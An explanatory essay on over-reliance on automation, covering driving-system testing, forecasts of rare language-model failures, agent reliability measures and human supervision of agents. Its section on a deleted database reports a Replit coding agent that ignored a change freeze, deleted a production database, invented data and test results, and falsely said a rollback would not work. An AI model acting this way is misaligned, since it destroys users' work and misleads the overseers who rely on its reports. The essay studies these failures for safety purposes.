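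Companies rely heavily on testing against lists of scenarios. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) describes this scenario-based testing as the dominant response to the huge distances that road testing would require. Scenario-based testing also fits ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on hazards caused by inadequate design. According to Salako and Muhammad, the standard calls for verification and validation before release and further safety work during operation.

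A catalogue entry might start as "a car cuts in from the right". Engineers turn this into a form software can read, then set ranges for the speed, the gap and the weather, and finally choose exact values for each test. With six such quantities and ten values of each, this one entry produces a million tests. Nobody can run every combination for a whole catalogue, so engineers usually set a coverage target, such as testing every range at least once. Zhao and colleagues object that full coverage shows which situations the engineers have tried, but not how much risk remains.

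A catalogue also isn't always better at finding failures than random driving, as Zhao and colleagues prove with a simple model. Suppose a catalogue has 100 types of scenario and engineers run 10,000 tests, 100 of each type. The car has one fault, which appears in 1% of the scenarios of one type.

| Share of ordinary driving that is this type | Chance that the catalogue finds the fault | Chance that 10,000 random scenarios find it |
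|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | about 10% |
| 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The catalogue does better than random driving when a type of condition is rare, because it tests that type more often. It does worse when the type is common, because too many of its tests cover other types. A catalogue therefore suits rare conditions, but only those someone has included.

Engineers also can't work out a failure rate from a catalogue unless they know how often each scenario occurs. Suppose a car passes 990 of 1,000 scenarios, a pass rate of 99%. If each of the ten it fails comes up once in ten million trips, those scenarios will cause a failure on about one trip in a million. If each comes up once in 10,000 trips, they will cause a failure on about one trip in 1,000.

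Zhao and colleagues accept that scenario tests can yield a failure rate if engineers use the real frequencies of each type of scenario and of the variations within it. Those frequencies are hard to measure for rare scenarios. A fleet making 500,000 trips a week would meet a scenario that occurs once in ten million trips about every 20 weeks. To measure its frequency to within 10%, the fleet would need to meet it about 100 times, which would take 38 years.

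Still, measuring how often a scenario occurs is easier than waiting for crashes. The scenario only has to appear on camera, and the car carrying the camera can have a human driver. With 100 times as many trips, the same measurement would take about 20 weeks, though new roads and roadworks would keep changing how often the scenario occurs.

### Does the simulator match the road?

Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator by running similar scenarios on real roads and comparing the results. In their made-up example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The engineers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. They get 83%, so the simulator fails the check. Running 4,000 simulations raises the confidence only to 91%. After they improve the simulator, its near-miss rate is 2.9%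 and it just passes.

With 50,000 more simulations, the engineers estimate the near-miss rate at between 2.7% and 3.0%. The 500 real scenarios are consistent with a much wider range, from about 1.8% to 5.0%. The extra simulations reduce uncertainty about the near-miss rate in the simulator more than about the rate on the road.

The check hardly works for rare failures. If a car fails once in a million scenarios, 500 real scenarios and a few thousand simulated ones will almost certainly include no failures. The two sets of results will then agree perfectly, even if the simulator leaves out the cause of every real failure. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a failed check is good evidence of a problem, but that confidence in a simulator must also come from the quality of its physics and of the work that went into building it. They add that missing a hazard that can kill someone is worse than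 wasting some engineering time on an imaginary failure.

A hand-built simulator contains only what its builders thought to include. Searches like adaptive stress testing can find combinations of events that nobody listed, but they can't add an elephant to a simulator that has no animals. Companies now try to overcome this limit with learned world simulators, which use models trained on video to generate scenes.

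In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a driving simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Most simulators of this kind learn only from a company's own driving, but Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so Waymo can simulate situations its fleet has never encountered. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and other vehicles, or convert dashcam footage into what the car's cameras and laser sensors would have detected. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way.

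Waymo's simulated scenes included a suburban street under floodwater, with furniture floating in it. Two months later, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater and drove into it. Waymo doesn't say how its software behaved in the simulated flood, and the recall that followed concerned faster roads, not a cul-de-sac like the simulated one. Nor can anyone count the failures that simulation prevented. But the example shows that besides generating a condition, engineers have to choose the right version of it, define what the car should do and notice if it does something else.

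Waymo published no figures for how closely the simulated sensor readings match real ones, and it acknowledges that quality becomes harder to maintain as a simulation gets longer. A world model also doesn't show how often rare events happen on the road, which is needed to estimate a failure rate. It may have learned what an elephant looks like from thousands of videos, but elephants are filmed far more often than drivers encounter them.

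### Tuning to the tests

Once engineers have used a test to improve a car, its result on that test no longer represents how it performs in general. Suppose there are 10,000 possible scenarios, and a car fails 5% of them. A test catalogue covers 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and the car fails 50. The engineers fix those 50 one by one, so the car now passes every scenario in the catalogue but still fails about 450 of the other 9,000.

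This doesn't require dishonesty, since the catalogue is meant for fixing failures. O'Kelly and colleagues make the related point that standard crash-test programmes, which use a fixed set of tests, have worked well for seat belts and airbags but are less suited to complex driving software.

One remedy is to hide some scenarios from the engineers. The car above would fail about 50 of 1,000 new scenarios, which would show that the repairs hadn't generalised. Hidden tests lose their value once the engineers start fixing the failures they reveal, so someone has to keep producing new ones. Generated scenarios make this easier, but if the same simulator produces both the old and the new tests, the car may pass the new ones only because it has been fitted to that simulator.

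### Extrapolating from the worst results

Researchers have tried to forecast language model failures that are too rare to appear in testing. A developer might test a model on 1,000 queries before releasing it to people who will send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that got a safe answer in testing might get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. By measuring that probability, they can see how close each query came to causing a failure.

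They then look only at the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the pattern to larger numbers. The method turns each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line and extend it. An invented example with only two points shows how it works:

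| Riskiness of the query | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The number of zeros, or the power of ten, falls by a third from the first row to the second, from six to four. The method assumes that it will fall by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. For example, if the riskiest query in 1,000 had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a harmful answer instead of 1 in 10,000, the last figure would be about 1 in 160.

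Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast how likely the riskiest query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 was to get the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

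The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten. Erring on the high side is safer, but a developer with a single forecast cannot tell whether it is badly wrong.

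A model can also be risky when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, there is a 99% chance of at least one harmful answer. When Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk from 1,000 queries, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

They objected to searching for prompts that make the model fail, and their objection applies equally to adaptive stress testing. A search can find failures too rare to matter in use and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Their own method assumes that test queries come from the same mix as real ones. This may not hold, because people trying to misuse a model will change their approach when it refuses, and ordinary users will find new uses for it.

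The largest deployments in the study had at most 1,000 times as many queries as the tests. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extending the line twice as far on a logarithmic scale, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight over that distance. Jones and colleagues also studied single answers and multiple-choice questions. Some of these questions were about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and in them the model chose an action but didn't carry it out.

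## Does the same pattern appear with AI agents that work on computers?

An AI agent carries out the actions it chooses, such as editing a program, issuing a refund or sending an email. Someone who has watched an agent do good work for weeks has the same reason to stop checking it as a driver using automation on a familiar road. But like the driver, she has little evidence of how the system will handle unusual situations.

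She has even fewer signs than the driver that conditions have changed. A car's developer can describe an operational design domain (ODD) in terms of roads, speeds and weather, but an agent accepts any request a user can type. A user might ask the same agent to correct a spelling mistake in the morning and reorganise a customer database in the afternoon. The agent's developer can't list these requests in advance, so the agent has no fixed ODD, and an operational profile written today may be wrong next month.

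Agents also fail far more often than aircraft or robotaxis. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%. Someone who gives an agent work like this sees it fall short every day, whereas nearly all customers of the invented car service have never seen it fail.

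A researcher can still trust an agent too much on particular tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. A researcher who mostly uses them for monitoring could overestimate their programming. Agents can also fail silently. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

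On the other hand, many of an agent's mistakes are easy to undo. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file in seconds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million individual actions by its customers' agents and classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these classifications and could not always tell real actions from tests.

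Even if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the risk could add up over a long task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain tasks, such as sending emails, so most tasks would include none. Whether an action is reversible also depends on the user's preparations, since deleting a file does little harm if she has a backup.

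### Why average success misleads

Developers usually describe an agent by its average success rate on a set of test tasks. The average doesn't show whether an agent that completed a task today will complete it again tomorrow. A measure called pass^k does. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks:

pass^k = average over all tasks of p^k

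Here p is the agent's chance of completing a given task on one attempt, and the attempts are independent. Three invented agents with the same average success rate have very different values for eight attempts:

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | 58% |
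| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, and never on the rest | 90% | 90% |

If a user instead picked eight different tasks at random, each of these agents would have only a 43% chance of completing all eight. The agents differ in how much the user can learn from past successes. The first agent will fail one time in ten however often it has succeeded before. After the second agent has succeeded at a task three times, it still has about a 7% chance of failing on the fourth attempt. One success from the third agent proves that it can do that task.

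A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With eight attempts, the first agent's chance is almost 100%. This measure suits a programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep the best, but not an agent that issues refunds, because a correct second attempt doesn't reverse a mistaken first refund.

Real agents seem to fall somewhere between the first and third. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives figures for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its pass^8 would be about 33%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average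 success rate but a pass^8 of 0.4%.

So a GPT-5 user could have learned a lot by noting which tasks worked. But METR runs each task only six times, and an agent that fails one time in ten would succeed on all six runs 53% of the time. Some of the tasks on which GPT-5 succeeded on every run probably weren't safe to leave unchecked.

### Fifty percent, eighty percent and beyond

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs an agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both lengths are the time a person needs for the task, not the time the agent spends on it.

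Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

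A user who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time, rather than 50%, can only hand over tasks a fifth to a tenth as long. Between the two Claude models, the task length at 50% success (the 50% horizon) grew by a factor of about 2.4, while the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4. The confidence intervals are too wide to conclude much from that difference, and METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the longer run.

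An 80% success rate is still very low for work that nobody checks. On METR's type of curve, the horizon for 99% success would be

99% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ (50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)^3.3

which comes to about 45 seconds for Opus 4.5 and 20 seconds for Opus 4.6. The newer model would look worse, but the more likely explanation is that the curve can't be stretched that far. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the answer.

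Failures on very short tasks may distort the 80% figures. In *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggests that Opus 4.5 would have had a much longer 80% horizon if it had completed every task shorter than a minute. The commenter also notes that the model succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to 16 hours. People judge how hard a job is partly by how long it would take them, but this is an unreliable guide to where an agent will fail.

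Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model's 80% horizon is in the range where difficulty hardly changes, a slight improvement in reliability could also lengthen it a great deal. GPT-5's 80% horizon on an earlier set of tasks was in that range, at 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

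The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the times recorded for people to complete the tasks, if as large as the typical difference between individual people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

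There are too few long tasks to measure the top of the range reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 was already 60.6 hours.

In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remained weaker at work that called for judgment. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

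Most of METR's earlier tasks were self-contained, with success criteria that a program could check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is large. He compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks and finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks was far shorter and grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because a researcher may step in to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded. But a user deciding what to leave unchecked needs figures for work like hers, which is probably closer to OpenAI's tasks than to METR's.

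### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether agents had become more reliable as they became more capable. The conference version, which followed a preprint, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

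They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Of its 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors, so the researchers used the other 26. They ran each task five times and measured four qualities with 12 metrics:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost.
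- Robustness is whether accuracy holds up when a tool breaks, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as changing a booking without authorisation, and how much harm results.

For consistency of outcome, each task gets a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The three invented agents above, all with 90% average success, would score 0.64, 0.68 and 1. With only five runs, the score somewhat overstates the consistency of an erratic agent, since even a task with a true success rate of 50% will score 0.2 on average.

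Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Every model's outcomes remained inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

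The predictability results matter most for deciding when to check an agent's work. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their average success rate. But users can't tell from calibration alone which tasks to inspect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. Rabanser and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated successes from failures. Newer models generally did better at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than their predecessors.

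Safety improved more clearly. The latest models broke far fewer of the airline's rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem. The researchers left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

How slow the progress looks depends partly on how the score is calculated. Two-thirds of the consistency measure concerns the agent's steps and costs, so an agent loses points for reaching the right answer by different routes on repeated runs. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness tests, which left little room for improvement. High enough accuracy also makes outcomes consistent, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task would score 0.96 for consistency of outcome. The 26 airline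 tasks are a very small sample, and neither benchmark was designed to find failures in rare conditions.

### How people supervise agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action unless she changes the settings. She can let it run without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve, and interrupt if she sees something wrong. Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience:

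| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (around 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

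The rise in automatic approval looks like the familiar pattern of people relaxing as a system builds up a good record. Anthropic interprets it more favourably because interruptions also rose. It suggests that experienced users stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead, perhaps with a better sense of when to step in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the change less favourably, saying users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the figures, since interruptions nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

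Interruptions could have risen without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose that, regardless of experience, users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand, because they can refuse a bad action before it happens, and 21% when the agent runs freely. If the share of turns on which it runs freely rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, which is the change Anthropic found. Separate interruption rates for the two ways of working would show how much of the rise comes from this shift. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

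Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude sort interruptions by reason, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone.

These data can't show whether experienced users are complacent, because they don't include the failures that users missed. A falling rate of interventions wouldn't show it either, because the agent might be making fewer mistakes. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

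Selection also makes the comparison harder. The data on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the February study had averaged about five a day. People who gave up early after a bad experience are not in that group.

Whether the new style of supervision is good enough depends on the mistake. If an agent rewrites the wrong part of a program, a user who notices ten minutes later can discard the changes and lose only that time. But an agent can delete a database before she has finished reading the command, and interrupting it then is too late. She could have prevented the deletion if the agent had needed her approval first. Software is also unusually easy to test before release, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the way programmers supervise agents may not work as well in law or medicine.

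Users who must approve every action may approve some without reading them. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for agents' requests. Most of those requests were probably fine, so users seldom had a reason to refuse, and the high rate doesn't prove that they approved without reading. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones will have almost the same approval rate as a user who approves everything unread.

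Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks take many steps, so approving each one is tedious. But complex tasks aren't always the dangerous ones, since a short command can do more damage than a week of programming.

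### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his production database, the live copy that held his real records. Rabanser and colleagues note that it did this despite instructions forbidding it. In public posts at the time, Lemkin said that he had ordered a freeze on changes, and that after the deletion the agent wrote that a rollback could not recover the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked.

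Complacency doesn't explain this accident well. Lemkin had been using the agent for little more than a week and had already complained that it was inventing data and test results, so he hadn't seen a long run of reliable work that could have made him overconfident. He was also following its work closely enough to write about it every day, but the agent acted before he could stop it. He had relied on a written instruction, which an agent may follow nearly every time and still break once. The agent could not have deleted the database if it had lacked permission to do so.

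The false message about the rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. If he had believed it and not tried the rollback, automation bias would have led him to give up data that he could still recover.

A single accident is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and a user's own history allows only a weak estimate. By the zero-failure bound, someone who has completed 750 sessions without losing data can rule out only loss rates above one in 250 sessions.

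## Which measures keep reliance within what a system can do?

A user who can't learn a system's failure rate from her own experience needs some other protection. Designers can try to change what she does, for instance by keeping her eyes on the road when she is driving, or they can change the system so that less depends on her.

### Warnings and training

A warning is easy to issue and puts the responsibility on the user. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly told drivers to be ready to step in at all times. Regulators reply that many drivers who had accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically.

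In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested how much a general warning achieves. In their experiment, 24 engineering students looked after the air supply of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told every student that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of the students then trained with an aid that caught all ten faults. For the other half, the aid missed two of the ten, and the experimenter made sure the students knew.

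In the test, the aid caught nine faults in a row and then missed the tenth. It missed another three faults later.

| | Warned only | Warned, with two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

Each group had about ten students, so the 80% is only eight people, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The students learned from one real miss what they had not learned from the warning, and by the second miss they did almost as well as the others.

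The students learned only a narrow lesson, though. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students, split almost equally between the two groups, ordered the wrong repair. A fifth of those students had looked at every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, training with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully, but it didn't make them watch more closely when the aid reported nothing. Trainers therefore have to include each kind of failure separately, and they can't include kinds that nobody has found yet.

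Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failures affected people's reliance on an aid more than good experience did. This may be why two misses in training can affect reliance so much. But the aid in the spacecraft experiment failed three times in 100 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether a driver who saw her car miss a stopped truck in a simulator would still be watching for one after a year of trips without a failure.

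Warnings may work better if they describe a particular weakness. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, some participants saw examples of confident and doubtful predictions beforehand. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI system's answer for the same lesion. Only this disclosure reliably brought people's trust in each prediction closer to the system's performance, and the improvement was small. A carmaker could similarly warn drivers that low sun can hide a stopped vehicle from the car's cameras, so they know when to watch most closely.

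### Monitoring the driver's attention

Many cars use a steering-wheel sensor to check whether the driver is paying attention. Tesla drivers in one study soon learned to satisfy this kind of sensor. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, told IIHS that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards are needed so that drivers who change their behavior also pay attention.

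A camera that follows the driver's eyes measures something closer to attention, but it can still be wrong. Reuters reporter Shepardson writes that the NTSB found Ford's monitoring did not deal effectively with distraction. Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* adds that such systems can't distinguish a driver watching the road from one holding a phone in front of her face.

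The camera also has to allow for glances at mirrors and road signs, so it can't sound an alert the moment the driver looks away. At 75 mph, a car travels 110 feet a second, so if the camera allows five seconds, the car will go 550 feet before the first alert. And a driver can look straight at a hazard while thinking about something else.

IIHS began rating safeguards for partial driving automation in March 2024. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that it rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. To earn a good rating, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands, use several kinds of escalating alert, involve the driver in automatic lane changes and switch off automated features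 if the driver unfastens their seat belt. The ratings assess the safeguards' features, so they don't show how many crashes better safeguards would prevent.

### Keeping the driver involved

Another approach is to hand the job back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). They used a flight simulation in which automation monitored the engine, like the one in the 1993 experiment on complacency. The volunteers flew three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only volunteers who had been missing too many failures took over. Control groups left the engine to the automation throughout.

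All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues found that the two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work caught significantly more failures afterward. The sessions ended about 40 minutes later, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts or how often people would need to repeat the manual work. In a car, a driver would get some practice from ten minutes of manual driving on a clear road, but she would learn nothing about how the automation handles a dust cloud.

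Shared steering keeps the driver involved by letting her move the car within its lane while the system keeps helping. For IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems allow shared steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car when the driver steers.

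The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's position and said what they would do. In one, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Owners with shared steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. When the pickup had been weaving, they were 48% less likely. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about their hands.

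Rules about hands-free driving can't easily explain the difference, because each side of the comparison includes one hands-free system (Ford's or General Motors') and one that requires hands on the wheel. But the survey recorded what drivers intended to do rather than how they drove, and people who choose a Ford may differ from people who choose a Tesla. Shared steering also does little for a driver who isn't looking. BlueCruise allows shared steering, and neither Ford driver in the two fatal crashes tried to brake.

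### Showing how far to trust the system

A system could instead show how much to trust it at that moment. The skin-lesion display included a reliability score, which compared how the model processed an image with how it processed its training examples. In one case, the model gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11. The low reliability score showed that the image was unlike those the model had learned from, which the melanoma score alone would not have revealed.

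Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that compares the two sides during use:

trust gap = estimate of the user's trust − estimate of the system's trustworthiness

Both estimates range from 0 to 1. When the gap between them passes a threshold, the program displays a warning and prompts the language model to respond, for example with an explanation.

The researchers ran 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, and found that the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on a benchmark but is right only 40% of the time on one user's tasks, and her trust in it is 0.95. The program calculates a gap of 0.05 between trust and trustworthiness and does nothing, although the real gap is 0.55. Judging a car in a snowstorm by its average failure rate is the same mistake.

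The program was also set to offer explanations to people who trusted it too much. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases where the researchers observed them, but this is weak evidence because there was no comparison group and the number of cases was small. Observers also entered the evidence about the system by hand, which would be impractical in ordinary use.

### Refusing to run, and stopping safely

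The most direct remedy for use outside the operational design domain (ODD) is a system that refuses to run there. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* gives the example of Mercedes' Drive Pilot, a conditional automation system authorised only for certain roads in California and Nevada. A car can check its position against a map quite reliably. It is harder to check whether a road is slippery or whether dust is impairing the cameras, and Tesla's visibility detector often failed to detect such impairment. Refusal also does not address gaps in what the system can handle inside the ODD.

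A detector for unfamiliar conditions could catch some of those gaps, but it will also flag conditions the car can handle. Over 100 million trips, the invented car service has about 1,000 failures in rare conditions and 100 in ordinary ones. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the rare conditions and the car stops each time. If every stop is safe, that prevents about 900 failures, more than four-fifths of the total. But if the detector also flags 1% of ordinary trips, the car will make nearly 1.1 million stops, more than nine in ten of them needless. The detector would have no net benefit if one stop in 1,200 caused a failure as serious as the ones it prevents.

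The car also needs a safe way to stop. SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Stopping on a hard shoulder may achieve this, but stopping in a live freeway lane at night probably won't. The car has to reach that state despite the fault, which may mean steering with a failed camera. Engineers can add spare sensors, brakes and computers to cover random faults, but a spare computer that runs the same software is likely to repeat the main computer's mistakes, such as misreading a lane closure.

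### Remote help and approvals

Remote assistance lets one person help many cars, as long as few of them call at once. In the earlier blackout example, 1,000 cars made 6,000 calls in an hour, each lasting three minutes. A team of 30 could answer at most 600. Answering them all promptly would take more than 300 people, who together would get only about ten calls an hour on a normal day. If better software let the cars handle 95% of the dark junctions alone, the team of 30 could answer the remaining 300 calls.

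The harm a delay causes also depends on where the car waits. A car that has pulled off the road can wait ten minutes without much harm, but one in the middle of a junction may block an ambulance. Remote workers also have to make decisions without having watched the situation develop, a problem Bainbridge described. The worker who wrongly confirmed that no children were near a school bus had to judge the scene from a distance.

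For AI agents, the equivalent of a call for help is a request for approval. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and eight of them are irreversible, in line with the 0.8% that Anthropic found. If a user spends ten seconds on each request, approving every action takes nearly three hours, and she will probably stop reading the requests. Approving only the eight irreversible actions takes 80 seconds.

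Requiring approval for irreversible actions works only if those actions are identified correctly. If an agent attempts eight irreversible actions a day and one in 20 is missed, it will carry one out without approval every two and a half days on average. Backups and limited permissions still help when this happens. A company can also make more actions reversible, for example by delaying deletions for 24 hours or emails for a few minutes.

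### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

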